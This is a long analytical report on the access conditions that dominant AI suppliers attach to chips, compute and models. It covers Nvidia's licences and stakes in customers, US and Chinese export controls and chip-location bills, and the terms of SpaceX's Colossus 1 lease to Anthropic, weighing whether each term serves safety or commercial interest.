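# The conditions that dominant suppliers attach to AI chips, computing power and models, and whose interests they serve

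## What access conditions are and how to tell whom they serve

Access conditions are suppliers' rules on who may buy AI chips, computing power and AI models, for what purpose, at what price and for how long. They matter because a few companies supply most of what everyone else in AI builds on. A hospital or start-up that wants to use a frontier model, one of the most capable available at the time, can choose from only a handful of developers, each with its own rules. Suppliers often justify a rule on safety grounds, saying that it keeps a dangerous ability away from people who would misuse it. The same rule may also protect the supplier's profits or carry out a government's policy towards a foreign competitor.

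Here, calling such a supplier dominant means only that its customers cannot easily replace it. It may not be dominant in the legal sense, which may bring duties to supply.

### From chip maker to application

The supply chain has four main levels. Chip makers such as Nvidia design accelerators, the specialised processors that do most of the computation in AI. Cloud companies buy accelerators by the thousand, install them in data centres and rent out the computing power, or compute. Model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use compute to train models and to run them for customers, which is called inference. They sell access mostly through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model that stays on the supplier's servers. Application companies build products on these models, such as a coding assistant or a tool for searching case law.

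*Antitrust & AI supply chains*, by the legal scholars Stucke and Ezrachi, says a competitive version of this chain would have several rivals at each level and no company active at more than one. The real chain differs on both counts. Google designs its own accelerators, rents them out alongside Nvidia's, develops frontier models and sells applications that use them. As Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) points out, Google is therefore both a large customer and a competitor of Nvidia, and Microsoft is in a similar position. Nvidia relies heavily on such buyers. The largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers, accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

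The same pattern holds between cloud companies and AI developers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies, including Google and Microsoft. SpaceX, which develops its own frontier models, now rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. Customers have also become suppliers, as Anthropic did when it entered the top ten providers of cloud infrastructure services for the first time in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026).

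Companies have ordinary reasons to spread across levels. One that owns both a model and the product built on it pays no licence fee for the model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) finds in a formal analysis that, without the fee, the combined company gains more from adapting the model to its product, so it puts in more effort and builds up experience that carries over to the next period. But if it must use its own model for everything, it cannot switch to a newcomer's model that might be cheaper to adapt. Whether the merger's benefits outweigh this loss depends on the case.

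A supplier that competes with its customers may profit when they do badly. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models a provider that sells API access to application developers while also selling its own application. Such a provider has some incentive towards foreclosure, which means weakening a rival by refusing it a necessary input or supplying that input on worse terms. The incentive is weaker where customers can switch providers cheaply, but switching can be more expensive than it looks. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) notes that several competing models may all run on the same cloud or the same make of chip, and that a customer that has fitted its data, security procedures and staff training to one company's products may pay heavily to leave.

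### Why the frontier has so few suppliers

Fixed costs explain much of this. If training a model costs F and each answer costs c to produce, then the average cost of q answers is c + F/q, which falls as q grows. A developer that answers ten times as many requests spends a tenth as much on training per answer. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, concluded from this and from the scarcity of data, talent and compute that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one company can serve it more cheaply than several. They expected intense competition among less capable models.

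The prediction has held up only in part. Vipra and Korinek assumed that c, the marginal cost of serving customers, was very low. But Epoch AI's interpretation of reported figures is that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference and half for research and training. Serving customers is therefore a large cost too, and its cost per customer falls less with scale than that of training. No single company has won, either. Epoch AI counts five developers at the frontier of compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind too close to rank with confidence.

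Nvidia holds roughly 90% of the accelerator market, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Nvidia's Trillion-Dollar Chip Market Has Friends and Foes Closing In* (2026). Market shares can miss chips that a company designs for itself, and these are substantial. Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI compute than anyone else at the end of 2025, thanks to its own chips. It also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at that date, up from 63% in early 2024. In the wider market for cloud services, Amazon had 26% in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026), and newer companies are taking market share from many established ones.

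*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the supply chain, compares the levels of the chain on a single index of concentration. The usual index of this type adds up the squares of the sellers' percentage shares, so ten equal sellers score 1,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000. The study gives about 1,150 for the use of models, 1,410 for cloud services, 4,174 for memory chips and 8,100 for chip packaging, and concludes that the debate about competition has focused on the least concentrated level. This is a useful corrective, but an index for a whole level averages over customers in very different positions. A company that wants documents summarised can pick from dozens of models, but access conditions constrain one that needs the strongest available model for finding software flaws, because it may have only two or three candidates.

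### Six kinds of condition

Access conditions come in six kinds, and a contract usually combines several. Apart from the rental prices, the examples are typical forms and not quotations from a particular contract.

- Who may buy: a developer blocks an ability for the public and offers it to customers it has vetted, under a trusted access programme.
- Permitted uses: a usage policy, the list of forbidden or restricted uses that forms part of the contract, rules out weapons development.
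- Monitoring and data retention: the supplier passes every request through a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks what it rates as dangerous, and stores the request for a set period.
- Use of outputs: a non-compete clause forbids the customer to build a competing model from the outputs, for instance by distillation, the training of one model on another's answers.
- Price and duration: customers renewing multi-year rentals of Nvidia's older Hopper chips agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, Nvidia's finance chief Colette Kress said in November 2026, as Observer reported.
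- Termination: a developer reserves the right to close an account at once if it suspects a breach.

How much force a term has depends on how the supplier delivers its product. A developer can cut off a customer's API access in seconds, but it cannot recall an open-weight model, one whose parameters customers download and run without the developer's continuing permission.

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) collected the usage policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Many concerned harm to other people, but developers also used the policies to keep competitors or whole industries from using their models. So a clause's inclusion in a list of harms is weak evidence that the developer wrote it to prevent harm.

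### Stated reason, motive and effect

Arguments about access conditions often confuse the supplier's stated reason, its motive and who benefits, though each requires different evidence. The stated reason can be read in an announcement or a contract, but it is evidence only of what the company says. Motive is much harder to establish, because people inside a company may back the same decision for different reasons, and the board papers and messages that would show those reasons seldom become public without a lawsuit or an official investigation. An observer can judge who benefits without knowing the motive, by looking at what happened to the danger the supplier cited, to prices and to the customers who lost access.

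The decision to keep a model's parameters secret shows how the answers can diverge. OpenAI has given safety as its reason. Stucke and Ezrachi quote Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and former chief scientist, on how much harm someone could do with increasingly capable models if they wanted to. They also report that critics reject this explanation, and they mention that a company might stay closed because it fears imitation by competitors. The effects are clearer. Secrecy makes it harder to remove a model's safeguards and harder to copy the model, and it makes customers go through the developer for every request. The same decision may therefore make the public safer and OpenAI richer, and neither result proves why OpenAI made it.

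Even a term that strengthens a supplier against all its rivals may have benefits. Vipra and Korinek argue that competitive pressure can push developers to release products early and skimp on safety research, so a more concentrated market might handle those risks better. They also warn that a fault in one model could spread through an entire economy that depends on it. Which effect prevails is an empirical question that doesn't depend on the supplier's sincerity.

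Sometimes a government sets the terms. An export control, which restricts the transfer of goods or technology to foreign countries or persons, may force a chip maker to refuse a buyer it wanted to supply. The term then mainly reflects the government's motives, but the supplier's interests still matter if it lobbied over the rule or if its own terms go further than the rule requires.

### Six tests and how they mislead

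Outsiders can rarely see the motive behind a term, so they have to judge the term by indirect evidence. Six tests help to gather that evidence, though none is decisive alone.

The first question is whether the term reduces the danger that the supplier names. Answering it requires working out who would cause the harm, what they would need from this supplier, and whether they could get the same thing elsewhere, perhaps from an open-weight model. If they could easily get around the term, it does little for safety. A year without incidents could mean either that the safeguard worked or that the threat was never real. A term can also be sincere but ineffective. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* found such policies difficult to enforce in practice, and that must be true of well-meant ones too.

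Whether a supplier treats similar customers equally is a sharper test of its motive. If it cuts off a customer that competes with it but keeps serving another that poses the same risk, safety explains little of the difference. But two customers are seldom alike in every other relevant way. A rival AI developer may both want the supplier's business and have the skill to extract a dangerous ability from a model, which makes it hard to tell whether the supplier is acting on safety or competition. Identical wording can also hide unequal treatment. For example, a ban on building competing models applies to every customer but restrains only those able to build one.

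Competition lawyers would also ask whether a milder term could have achieved the same purpose. In PYMNTS's *Regulators Target the Fine Print Behind AI Power Plays*, Minna Naranjo of the law firm Morgan Lewis recommends that companies limit exclusive deals by duration, product, type of customer or use. Companies should also be ready to document why less restrictive options would have failed. The advice concerns business partnerships, but it also applies to access conditions. For example, a supplier worried about one type of request could block those requests and keep serving the customer. This test tends to be unfair to suppliers, because outsiders have not seen the milder measures a supplier tried and abandoned. A term that looks milder may also just burden the customer in a different way, for example by letting it keep access only if the supplier stores and reads everything it sends.

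A company interested only in profit will quite often accept a term that costs it money, so the cost doesn't show that the term is sincere. Turning customers away can improve a supplier's reputation with regulators or with large buyers who prefer a cautious supplier. Selling at a loss can drive out a competitor, a risk that Vipra and Korinek raise for model developers. When chips are so scarce that renters will pay up to double for old ones, a cloud company that refuses one customer can probably rent the same capacity to another and lose almost nothing. A term that costs the supplier little may still be entirely justified, such as a developer's ban on help with nerve agents, which gives up hardly any revenue.

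Timing is easier to establish than cost. A restriction that follows a worrying test result or an attack fits the safety explanation, and one that follows a rival's product launch or a takeover fits the commercial one. But both kinds of event are so frequent in AI that almost any date is close to one of each. Launching a stronger model also raises the danger and the supplier's earnings at once, and a company may need months to turn a finding into a rule. How long a term lasts matters too. Rishi Satia, Naranjo's colleague, warns of restraints that were defensible when a venture began but no longer are. Stucke and Ezrachi describe platform owners, including Google with Android, that attracted developers with generous terms and tightened those terms once the developers could not easily leave. Such tightening follows the customers' dependence, whether or not the danger has changed.

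Finally, can an outsider check the supplier's claim? Published criteria, records open to an auditor and test results that other researchers can repeat all help. Developers rarely disclose how they enforce their usage policies, according to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, so outsiders have to take most claims about enforcement on trust. Some of that secrecy is justified, because a full account of what a safety classifier blocks would help people evade it. Published numbers may also come from someone with a stake in them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 executives of large companies and put OpenAI's share of the companies' spending on models at about 56%, as The Decoder reported. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, ranked Anthropic first in mid-2025 in its *Change in Enterprise LLM API Market Share*, with 32% of business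 use against 25% for OpenAI. Both may be accurate, since one survey measured spending and the other usage, at different times and among different companies, but the charts alone are not enough to confirm this.

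## Nvidia's chip sales and the terms set on them

Nvidia, a Californian company, sells most of the world's AI accelerators. It decides which customers get scarce chips first, how long they get to pay and what its software licences allow. The American and Chinese governments decide which of its chips may reach China, and both have attached their own conditions.

### How easily buyers can go elsewhere

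Estimates of Nvidia's market share range from 80% to 90%. The higher figure comes from Advisor Perspectives, and the lower from the title of *NVIDIA AI Chip Market Share at 80%*, a blog post by Altium, which makes circuit-design software. Both figures are approximate. Most chip designers don't disclose their sales, and Epoch AI warns that its own estimates of those sales are often significantly uncertain.

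A buyer whom Nvidia turned away could not simply have gone to Amazon, which designs accelerators under the name Trainium. By early 2026 Amazon had committed its whole supply of the newest version, Trainium3, for the rest of the year. Altium puts the revenue of Amazon's custom chip business at $10 billion a year in 2026, while Nvidia's data-centre revenue is running at more than forty times that.

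AMD, like Nvidia, sells accelerators to other companies' data centres. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counted mentions of each make of chip in research papers. Mentions of AMD's chips rose from 251 in 2025 to 472 in 2026, but Nvidia stayed far ahead. These counts are a better guide to researchers' habits than to what cloud companies buy. Those habits matter because researchers write software for the chips they know, and much of that software relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform.

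Some customers can replace Nvidia more easily than others. Google can bargain with Nvidia because it meets much of its need with chips it designs itself. A start-up whose code relies on CUDA has far less choice.

### Allocation, credit and software licences

When Nvidia (2025) reported its results that November, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "Cloud GPUs are sold out." GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the type of accelerator Nvidia makes. Nine months later, in Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), management said that customers' forecasts pointed to 100% growth the following year but that Nvidia expected about 70% because it could not get enough supply. At face value, those figures mean Nvidia could meet 85% of demand (1.7/2). The true gap may be smaller, since buyers who expect a shortage tend to ask for more than they need, but some customers still have to wait, and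 Nvidia chooses which ones.

Nvidia is also buying up inputs. Tom's Hardware reported that its supply commitments reached $390 billion in October 2026, up from $279 billion three months earlier, mainly because of multi-year contracts for memory chips. A company needs such commitments to make more accelerators, but they may also leave less memory for AMD and other rivals, even if Nvidia never refuses to supply anyone.

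Nvidia has given customers longer to pay. The investor Tunguz (2026) calculates that its average wait for payment rose from 45 days to 60, with customers owing it $63 billion. Some of that rise may be ordinary fluctuation, as Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* reported 51 days for the quarter to January 2026.

In a newer arrangement, Nvidia helps smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, known as neoclouds, to finance data centres. Neoclouds often struggle to borrow for a data centre that has no tenants yet. Nvidia satisfies the banks by promising to pay for a minimum part of the capacity, and in return takes a share of the rental income above that minimum. "We get paid twice," said Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress (Fortune, 2026). The neocloud gets a data centre that it might not otherwise have built, and Nvidia continues to earn income from the computing power long after the sale.

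Nvidia's software licences also restrict how buyers use its chips after the sale. In late 2017 Nvidia changed the licence for its GeForce consumer card drivers to forbid using them in data centres, except for blockchain processing. Nvidia said the cards were not built for the heat and constant load. That may be true, but it could have excluded data centre use from the warranty instead. The ban also stops data centres from replacing expensive accelerators with much cheaper gaming cards.

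The CUDA licence forbids users to reverse-engineer the output of Nvidia's tools to translate it for another maker's chips, in wording that drew press attention in 2024. The clause targets translation layers, which would let a finished CUDA program run unchanged on a rival chip and make leaving Nvidia much cheaper. Customers may still rewrite their own programs for AMD chips. The clause does not appear to reduce any danger to the public.

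### Stakes in its own customers

Nvidia also owns stakes in companies that compete for its chips. In the journal *ProMarket*, Jing, who worked on the US Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI partnerships, cites its stakes in OpenAI, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and CoreWeave, a neocloud. She argues that while chips are scarce, Nvidia has a reason to serve these companies before their competitors or charge them less, but writes that no public evidence suggests it has done so. Jing discloses that she owns shares in Nvidia and Microsoft and has worked for a company that sells GPUs.

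Hudson Labs, a financial research firm, puts Nvidia's stakes in private companies at $99 billion in July 2026, up from $22.3 billion a year before. Its guarantees rose from $3.5 billion to $108.5 billion over the same year, nearly all of it for data-centre leases connected with OpenAI. If OpenAI failed to use that space, Nvidia might have to pay for it. These figures are evidence that Nvidia has a motive to favour companies it backs, but they do not show that it has supplied any of them ahead of other customers. To establish that, an investigator would need to compare delivery dates and prices for similar orders from companies with and without Nvidia's money.

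Jing says that Nvidia's duty to its shareholders would require it to favour the companies it has invested in, which seems too strong. The largest cloud companies bring in more than half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, several of them compete with OpenAI, and Google and Amazon could respond to bad treatment by making more of their own chips. Small developers can't make that threat, so any favouritism would probably come at their expense.

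### US licences and the government's share

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls chip exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to stay within the limits. When BIS barred those chips in October 2023, Nvidia introduced the H20, a weaker processor for Chinese buyers. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 too.

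In August 2025 President Trump confirmed that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from certain chip sales to China, including the H20. AMD agreed to the same rate. The legal basis was doubtful. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, the 2018 act forbids fees for licence applications, and Nvidia told investors that month that the government had published no regulation requiring the payment. There was soon little revenue to share. Beijing voiced security concerns about Nvidia's chips and urged companies to buy Chinese ones, and Nvidia's next forecast assumed no H20 sales, according to NZ Herald's *'Spending could tighten'*.

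On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 and that the government's share would be 25%, as told in Daily Sabah's *Trump clears way for Nvidia to sell its H200 AI chips* (2025). BIS published the rule on 15 January 2026. Until then it had presumed that it would refuse such licences, and now it would judge each application separately. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions:

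- exports must not reduce the production capacity available to American customers
- shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped to US customers for domestic use
- Chinese buyers must follow compliance procedures, including screening
- an independent laboratory in the US must test the chips.

The last of these also gives the government a way to collect its money. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips sent to the US for testing count as imports. The government charges a 25% tariff on them under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president tax imports on national-security grounds. The tariff takes the place of a levy on exports, which might have been unlawful.

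The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports* reported the first approval in February 2026. Washington eventually cleared ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But Beijing withheld permission for large-scale imports, and about 600,000 H200s accumulated in Hong Kong, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia still sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, accounting for about 2% of its revenue.

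On 17 November 2026 Kress, by then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia had stopped these shipments. She gave no reason, and the date fits several explanations equally well. Huang had resigned five days earlier after reports of his relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer under investigation for smuggling chips to China. He returned later that month. An analyst quoted in CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* thought Nvidia wanted to reassure regulators. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites a Georgetown University researcher who noted that China had already been largely refusing deliveries, in which case Nvidia gave up very little.

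Two days later another rule came into force, for chips that never enter China. A Chinese company can rent computing power in Malaysia, for example, and train a model there remotely. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from China and certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 of these chips. A data centre that takes on such customers after the sale also needs authorisation, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Those already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

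The legal basis is again uncertain. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the rule appears to expand the agency's authority. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year, but Kress said it would not reduce total revenue, since other customers were waiting for the chips. If she is right, Nvidia can comply with quite severe restrictions during a shortage at almost no cost, so its compliance is weak evidence of its motives.

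### What a revenue share has to do with safety

American officials warn that China might use the chips for military purposes or to overtake the US in AI. The 25% payment doesn't change how fast a chip computes, and its rate doesn't depend on who the buyer is or what the buyer does. Trump's own justification, as quoted in HotHardware's *NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Exports To China Finally Approved*, was American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers. He did not claim that the payment itself made anyone safer.

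The best safety argument for the charge is probably that it makes the chips more expensive. If Nvidia passed on the whole 25%, a Chinese company with a fixed budget could buy a fifth fewer chips (1/1.25 = 0.8). But Nvidia might absorb part of the charge, and a rich buyer might pay the higher price without buying fewer chips. The limit of half the American volume restricts quantities directly, and the laboratory tests check that the chip is the model on the licence. Both would work without any payment.

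Taking a percentage of sales also gives the government a reason to want more of them. HotHardware cites an estimate that Nvidia could have sold China about $23 billion of H200s in a year, and the government's quarter share would have been nearly $6 billion. The agency that reviews each licence on security grounds is therefore part of a government that earns money from approvals. That doesn't prove that money decided any application. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under-secretary responsible, defended the policy by saying that controlled sales would strengthen American technology, an argument that doesn't depend on the tariff revenue.

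### Bills on buyer priority and location checks

Senator Jim Banks's Gain AI Act would have made chip makers offer their processors to American companies before selling them to China. Congress dropped it from the annual defence law in December 2025 after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* describes a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 at which Huang said the best chips should go to US companies, and Banks replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting his bill. The H200 rule keeps part of the bill's idea by protecting American supply.

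Giving American buyers priority serves a mixed purpose at best. It helps them in a shortage whether or not a Chinese buyer is dangerous, and once American demand is met, the chips may still go to China. Banks's current bill, the AI Overwatch Act, is closer to a security measure. It would block sales of chips at the level of Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. An earlier House version would also have let Congress stop individual licences, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

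The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 to counter smuggling, would have the Commerce Department require a way of knowing where exported chips are. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one method, in which a server at a known place sends the chip a signal and the chip returns a cryptographic proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives t seconds after the signal was sent, the chip can be no further away than ct/2, where c is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. For a server in Kuala Lumpur, that rules out Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away. A slow reply is less informative, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. A chip that never goes online can't be checked this way.

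There is a lot of smuggling for the Chip Security Act to catch. Transformer cites a *Financial Times* investigation that found $1 billion of Nvidia chips reaching China in three months. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported that US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth. Nvidia has called the known diversion "insignificant". The bill would help to find smuggled chips, but it gives nobody a way to switch them off. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, plans a stricter bill that would require every advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting.

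The industry's account looks weakest on feasibility. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the opposite, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Only his word supports this, he has a bill to pass, and he says they never put it in writing. But on 30 November 2026, three days before its chief executive was due to appear before the Senate, Nvidia announced that it would require neocloud customers outside the US to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for government audits. This condition is similar to the requirements that the association had called potentially unworkable.

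Nvidia's private controls had not satisfied Congress. In June 2025, Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list. That November, Huang said publicly that the company had found no diversion of its chips to China. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that he told the senators his statements had been truthful and that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe Megaspeed was diverting chips. Megaspeed says it complies with export controls. A cautious company may well stop selling to a customer before it has proof, so Huang's statement could have been honest despite the list. But because the list was secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether Nvidia was being cautious or concealing something. A location check that officials can audit would help with that.

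By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act in the next defence bill, which had not yet passed.

### China's conditions

China began setting terms on Nvidia before the H200 dispute. In 2019 Nvidia agreed to buy Mellanox, an Israeli maker of the fast networking equipment that joins thousands of accelerators into one system, for $6.9 billion. Both companies sold in China, so the merger needed approval under China's Anti-Monopoly Law. The State Administration for Market Regulation approved it in April 2020 on the condition that Nvidia keep supplying China with its accelerators and Mellanox's equipment on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The conditions also barred Nvidia from forcing customers to buy the two together and required it to keep its products working with other makers' equipment.

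These are ordinary remedies for a merger of this kind. They address the risk that a company that owns both the accelerators and the network will make rivals' networks work badly with its chips. In 2022 the US government began to forbid some of the sales covered by the duty to supply, so Nvidia could no longer fully satisfy both governments.

The Chinese regulator opened an investigation into Nvidia's compliance in December 2024, a week after the US tightened its chip controls. In September 2025, during US-China trade talks in Madrid, the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the law and said it would investigate further. The timing suggests that Beijing was using the case as a bargaining tool, though Nvidia may also have breached the conditions. Zheng (2025) notes in *Antitrust in artificial intelligence infrastructure* that the EU, the US and China have all opened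 investigations into large technology companies, including Nvidia, over their power in this market.

In 2020 China required Nvidia to keep selling it accelerators, but by 2026 it was delaying shipments of them in Hong Kong.

### Whether the controls work

Huang has argued for years that export controls are self-defeating because Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei. In his view, Huawei will then use the earnings to develop better chips, and Chinese developers will learn to write for its hardware instead of Nvidia's. In *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?* (Los Angeles Times, 2025), he said he supported export controls in principle but that restrictions had not slowed China, and that Chinese buyers would not accept degraded chips. Huang has valued the Chinese market at about $50 billion in the coming years, so Nvidia has an obvious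 interest in the argument, which is a reason to check it but doesn't refute it. Senator John Kennedy dismissed Huang as not "an objective, credible source" on the question.

Supporters of the controls say that the American lead rests on computing power, that American companies make the best chips and that selling them gives the lead away. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025) reported that six senators from both parties made this case in December 2025 for a bill to freeze the permitted level of chips for at least 30 months. Supporters have their own interests too. Being tough on China is popular in both parties, and American AI developers, some of which have lobbied for controls, would face weaker Chinese rivals and less competition for scarce chips.

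The two sides disagree mostly about how fast Chinese factories can replace what the controls block. Huang can point to the money flowing into Chinese chip makers such as Moore Threads, a would-be rival to Nvidia whose shares rose 500% on their first day of trading. But a share price reflects what investors expect, and Beijing was supporting its chip makers regardless of the controls. Beijing's reluctance to let in the H200, even after Washington permitted the sales, also counts against the idea that selling to China would keep the country dependent on Nvidia.

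The same reluctance makes the H200 ban look less valuable than its supporters claim, because China was turning away chips that it could have had. But Chinese companies behave as if they are short of chips. They have rented American chips in Singapore and Malaysia, and smugglers have found buyers for very large shipments. That is fairly good evidence that Chinese chips were not yet an adequate substitute and that the controls were hampering Chinese developers to some extent. It doesn't show what will happen once Huawei has had several more years of protected sales.

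## Computing power leased to AI developers by rivals and investors

Nvidia's largest customers rent out many of their chips, often to AI developers that compete with them or in which they own shares. Because they can take the machines back, they keep leverage over renters that a chip seller mostly loses once the chips are delivered.

### SpaceX's lease to Anthropic

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all the computing power of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and over 300 megawatts of capacity. SpaceX owned the site, which its AI business, formerly xAI, had built to train Grok, a competitor of Anthropic's Claude models. Three months earlier SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, had called Anthropic "evil" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*).

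SpaceX had ordinary business reasons to rent out the site. It had moved its own training to the newer Colossus 2. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had also struggled to link Colossus 1 to its other data centres, because of delays in the connection and mismatched chips. SpaceX was also about to sell shares to the public, and analysts told Roytburg that a well-known tenant would help it present itself to investors as a cloud company. One of them, Antoine Chkaiban of New Street Research, said Musk would not want billions of dollars' worth of chips sitting idle. He estimated the rent at $3 billion to $4 billion a year, but it turned out to be about $15 billion.

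Anthropic, by contrast, had more customers than it could serve. It immediately used the new capacity to raise usage limits on its coding tool and for API customers of its Opus models, The Next Web reported in *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*.

### Three years or six months

SpaceX disclosed the price on 20 May in its prospectus, the document a company must publish before offering shares. Under the terms quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while SpaceX brought the capacity into service. Either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Thirty-six months at the full rate comes to $45 billion, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the total just below that.

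A week later Musk described the same deal as a 180-day lease that either side could cancel with 90 days' notice. "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's," he wrote. The Next Web read this as contradicting the three-year version and calculated that six months would be worth at most $7.5 billion. But it also reported that the notice period would follow the 180 days, which would make the minimum term nine months, worth $11.25 billion.

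SpaceX's final prospectus, dated 12 June, largely resolves the matter. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes a sentence that allows either side to give notice after the first three months. With the 90 days' notice added, that makes about 180 days, so Musk and the prospectus were describing the same contract. Anthropic would pay about $45 billion if neither side left before May 2029, and no more than $7.5 billion if one left as soon as it could. The start-up discount for May and June affects the smaller sum much more, because it covers two of the six months. Anthropic would owe $5 billion for July to October at the full rate, plus the discounted fee for the first two months, which has not been published.

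The short notice period also helped SpaceX keep the contracts private. On 29 May the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing them. SpaceX's lawyers replied that the company had to file only contracts on which its business substantially depended. They argued that the Anthropic agreements didn't qualify because either side could leave on 90 days' notice and SpaceX could easily find other customers for the capacity during a shortage.

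Ninety days is much longer than the notice xAI gave its own API customers. On the eve of the Anthropic announcement, it told them that it would shut down several Grok models on 15 May, less than two weeks later. One developer complained that they had just spent time and money moving to one of these models. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, wondered whether xAI had been running the models on Colossus 1, which would explain the short notice, but he had no evidence for this.

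### The right to reclaim the compute

Musk had also stated a safety condition for the lease. He wrote on X, the social network he owns, that he had spent a lot of time with senior Anthropic staff the week before and was impressed by their efforts to make Claude good for humanity. He said that SpaceX would supply other AI companies that took "the right steps", just as it launches satellites for its competitors, but that it reserved the right to take the compute back "if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity".

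No published contract text contains this right. Roytburg found that the press release did not mention it and that it was unclear whether the contract did. SpaceX never filed the contracts. Anthropic published its own prospectus in October with 33 exhibits. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists agreements with Amazon, Google and the chip designer Broadcom among them, but none with SpaceX. Both companies' prospectuses describe the 90-day exit without mentioning harm to humanity. The unpublished text may still contain such a clause, but if it doesn't, Musk's post would hardly entitle SpaceX to break a signed contract.

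Musk did not define harm or say who would judge it. Willison presumes that Musk would decide himself, and calls this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic. The worry is reasonable, because Musk went from calling the company evil in February to praising its staff in May, and nothing published would stop him from changing his mind again. Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management gave the deal an 80% chance of lasting two years, and attributed his doubt more to Musk's history than to the wording of any provision.

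Musk's other reason for wanting the chips back was that SpaceX might need the capacity itself. In his posts about the 180-day term, he said this could happen "if compute gets super tight", in which case SpaceX would give Anthropic a reasonable way out. This is an ordinary interest for a company leasing out its own equipment. Anthropic could do nothing to prevent a recall based on SpaceX's needs, but it could in principle avoid triggering the harm condition, which depends on what its models do, if it knew what counted as harm.

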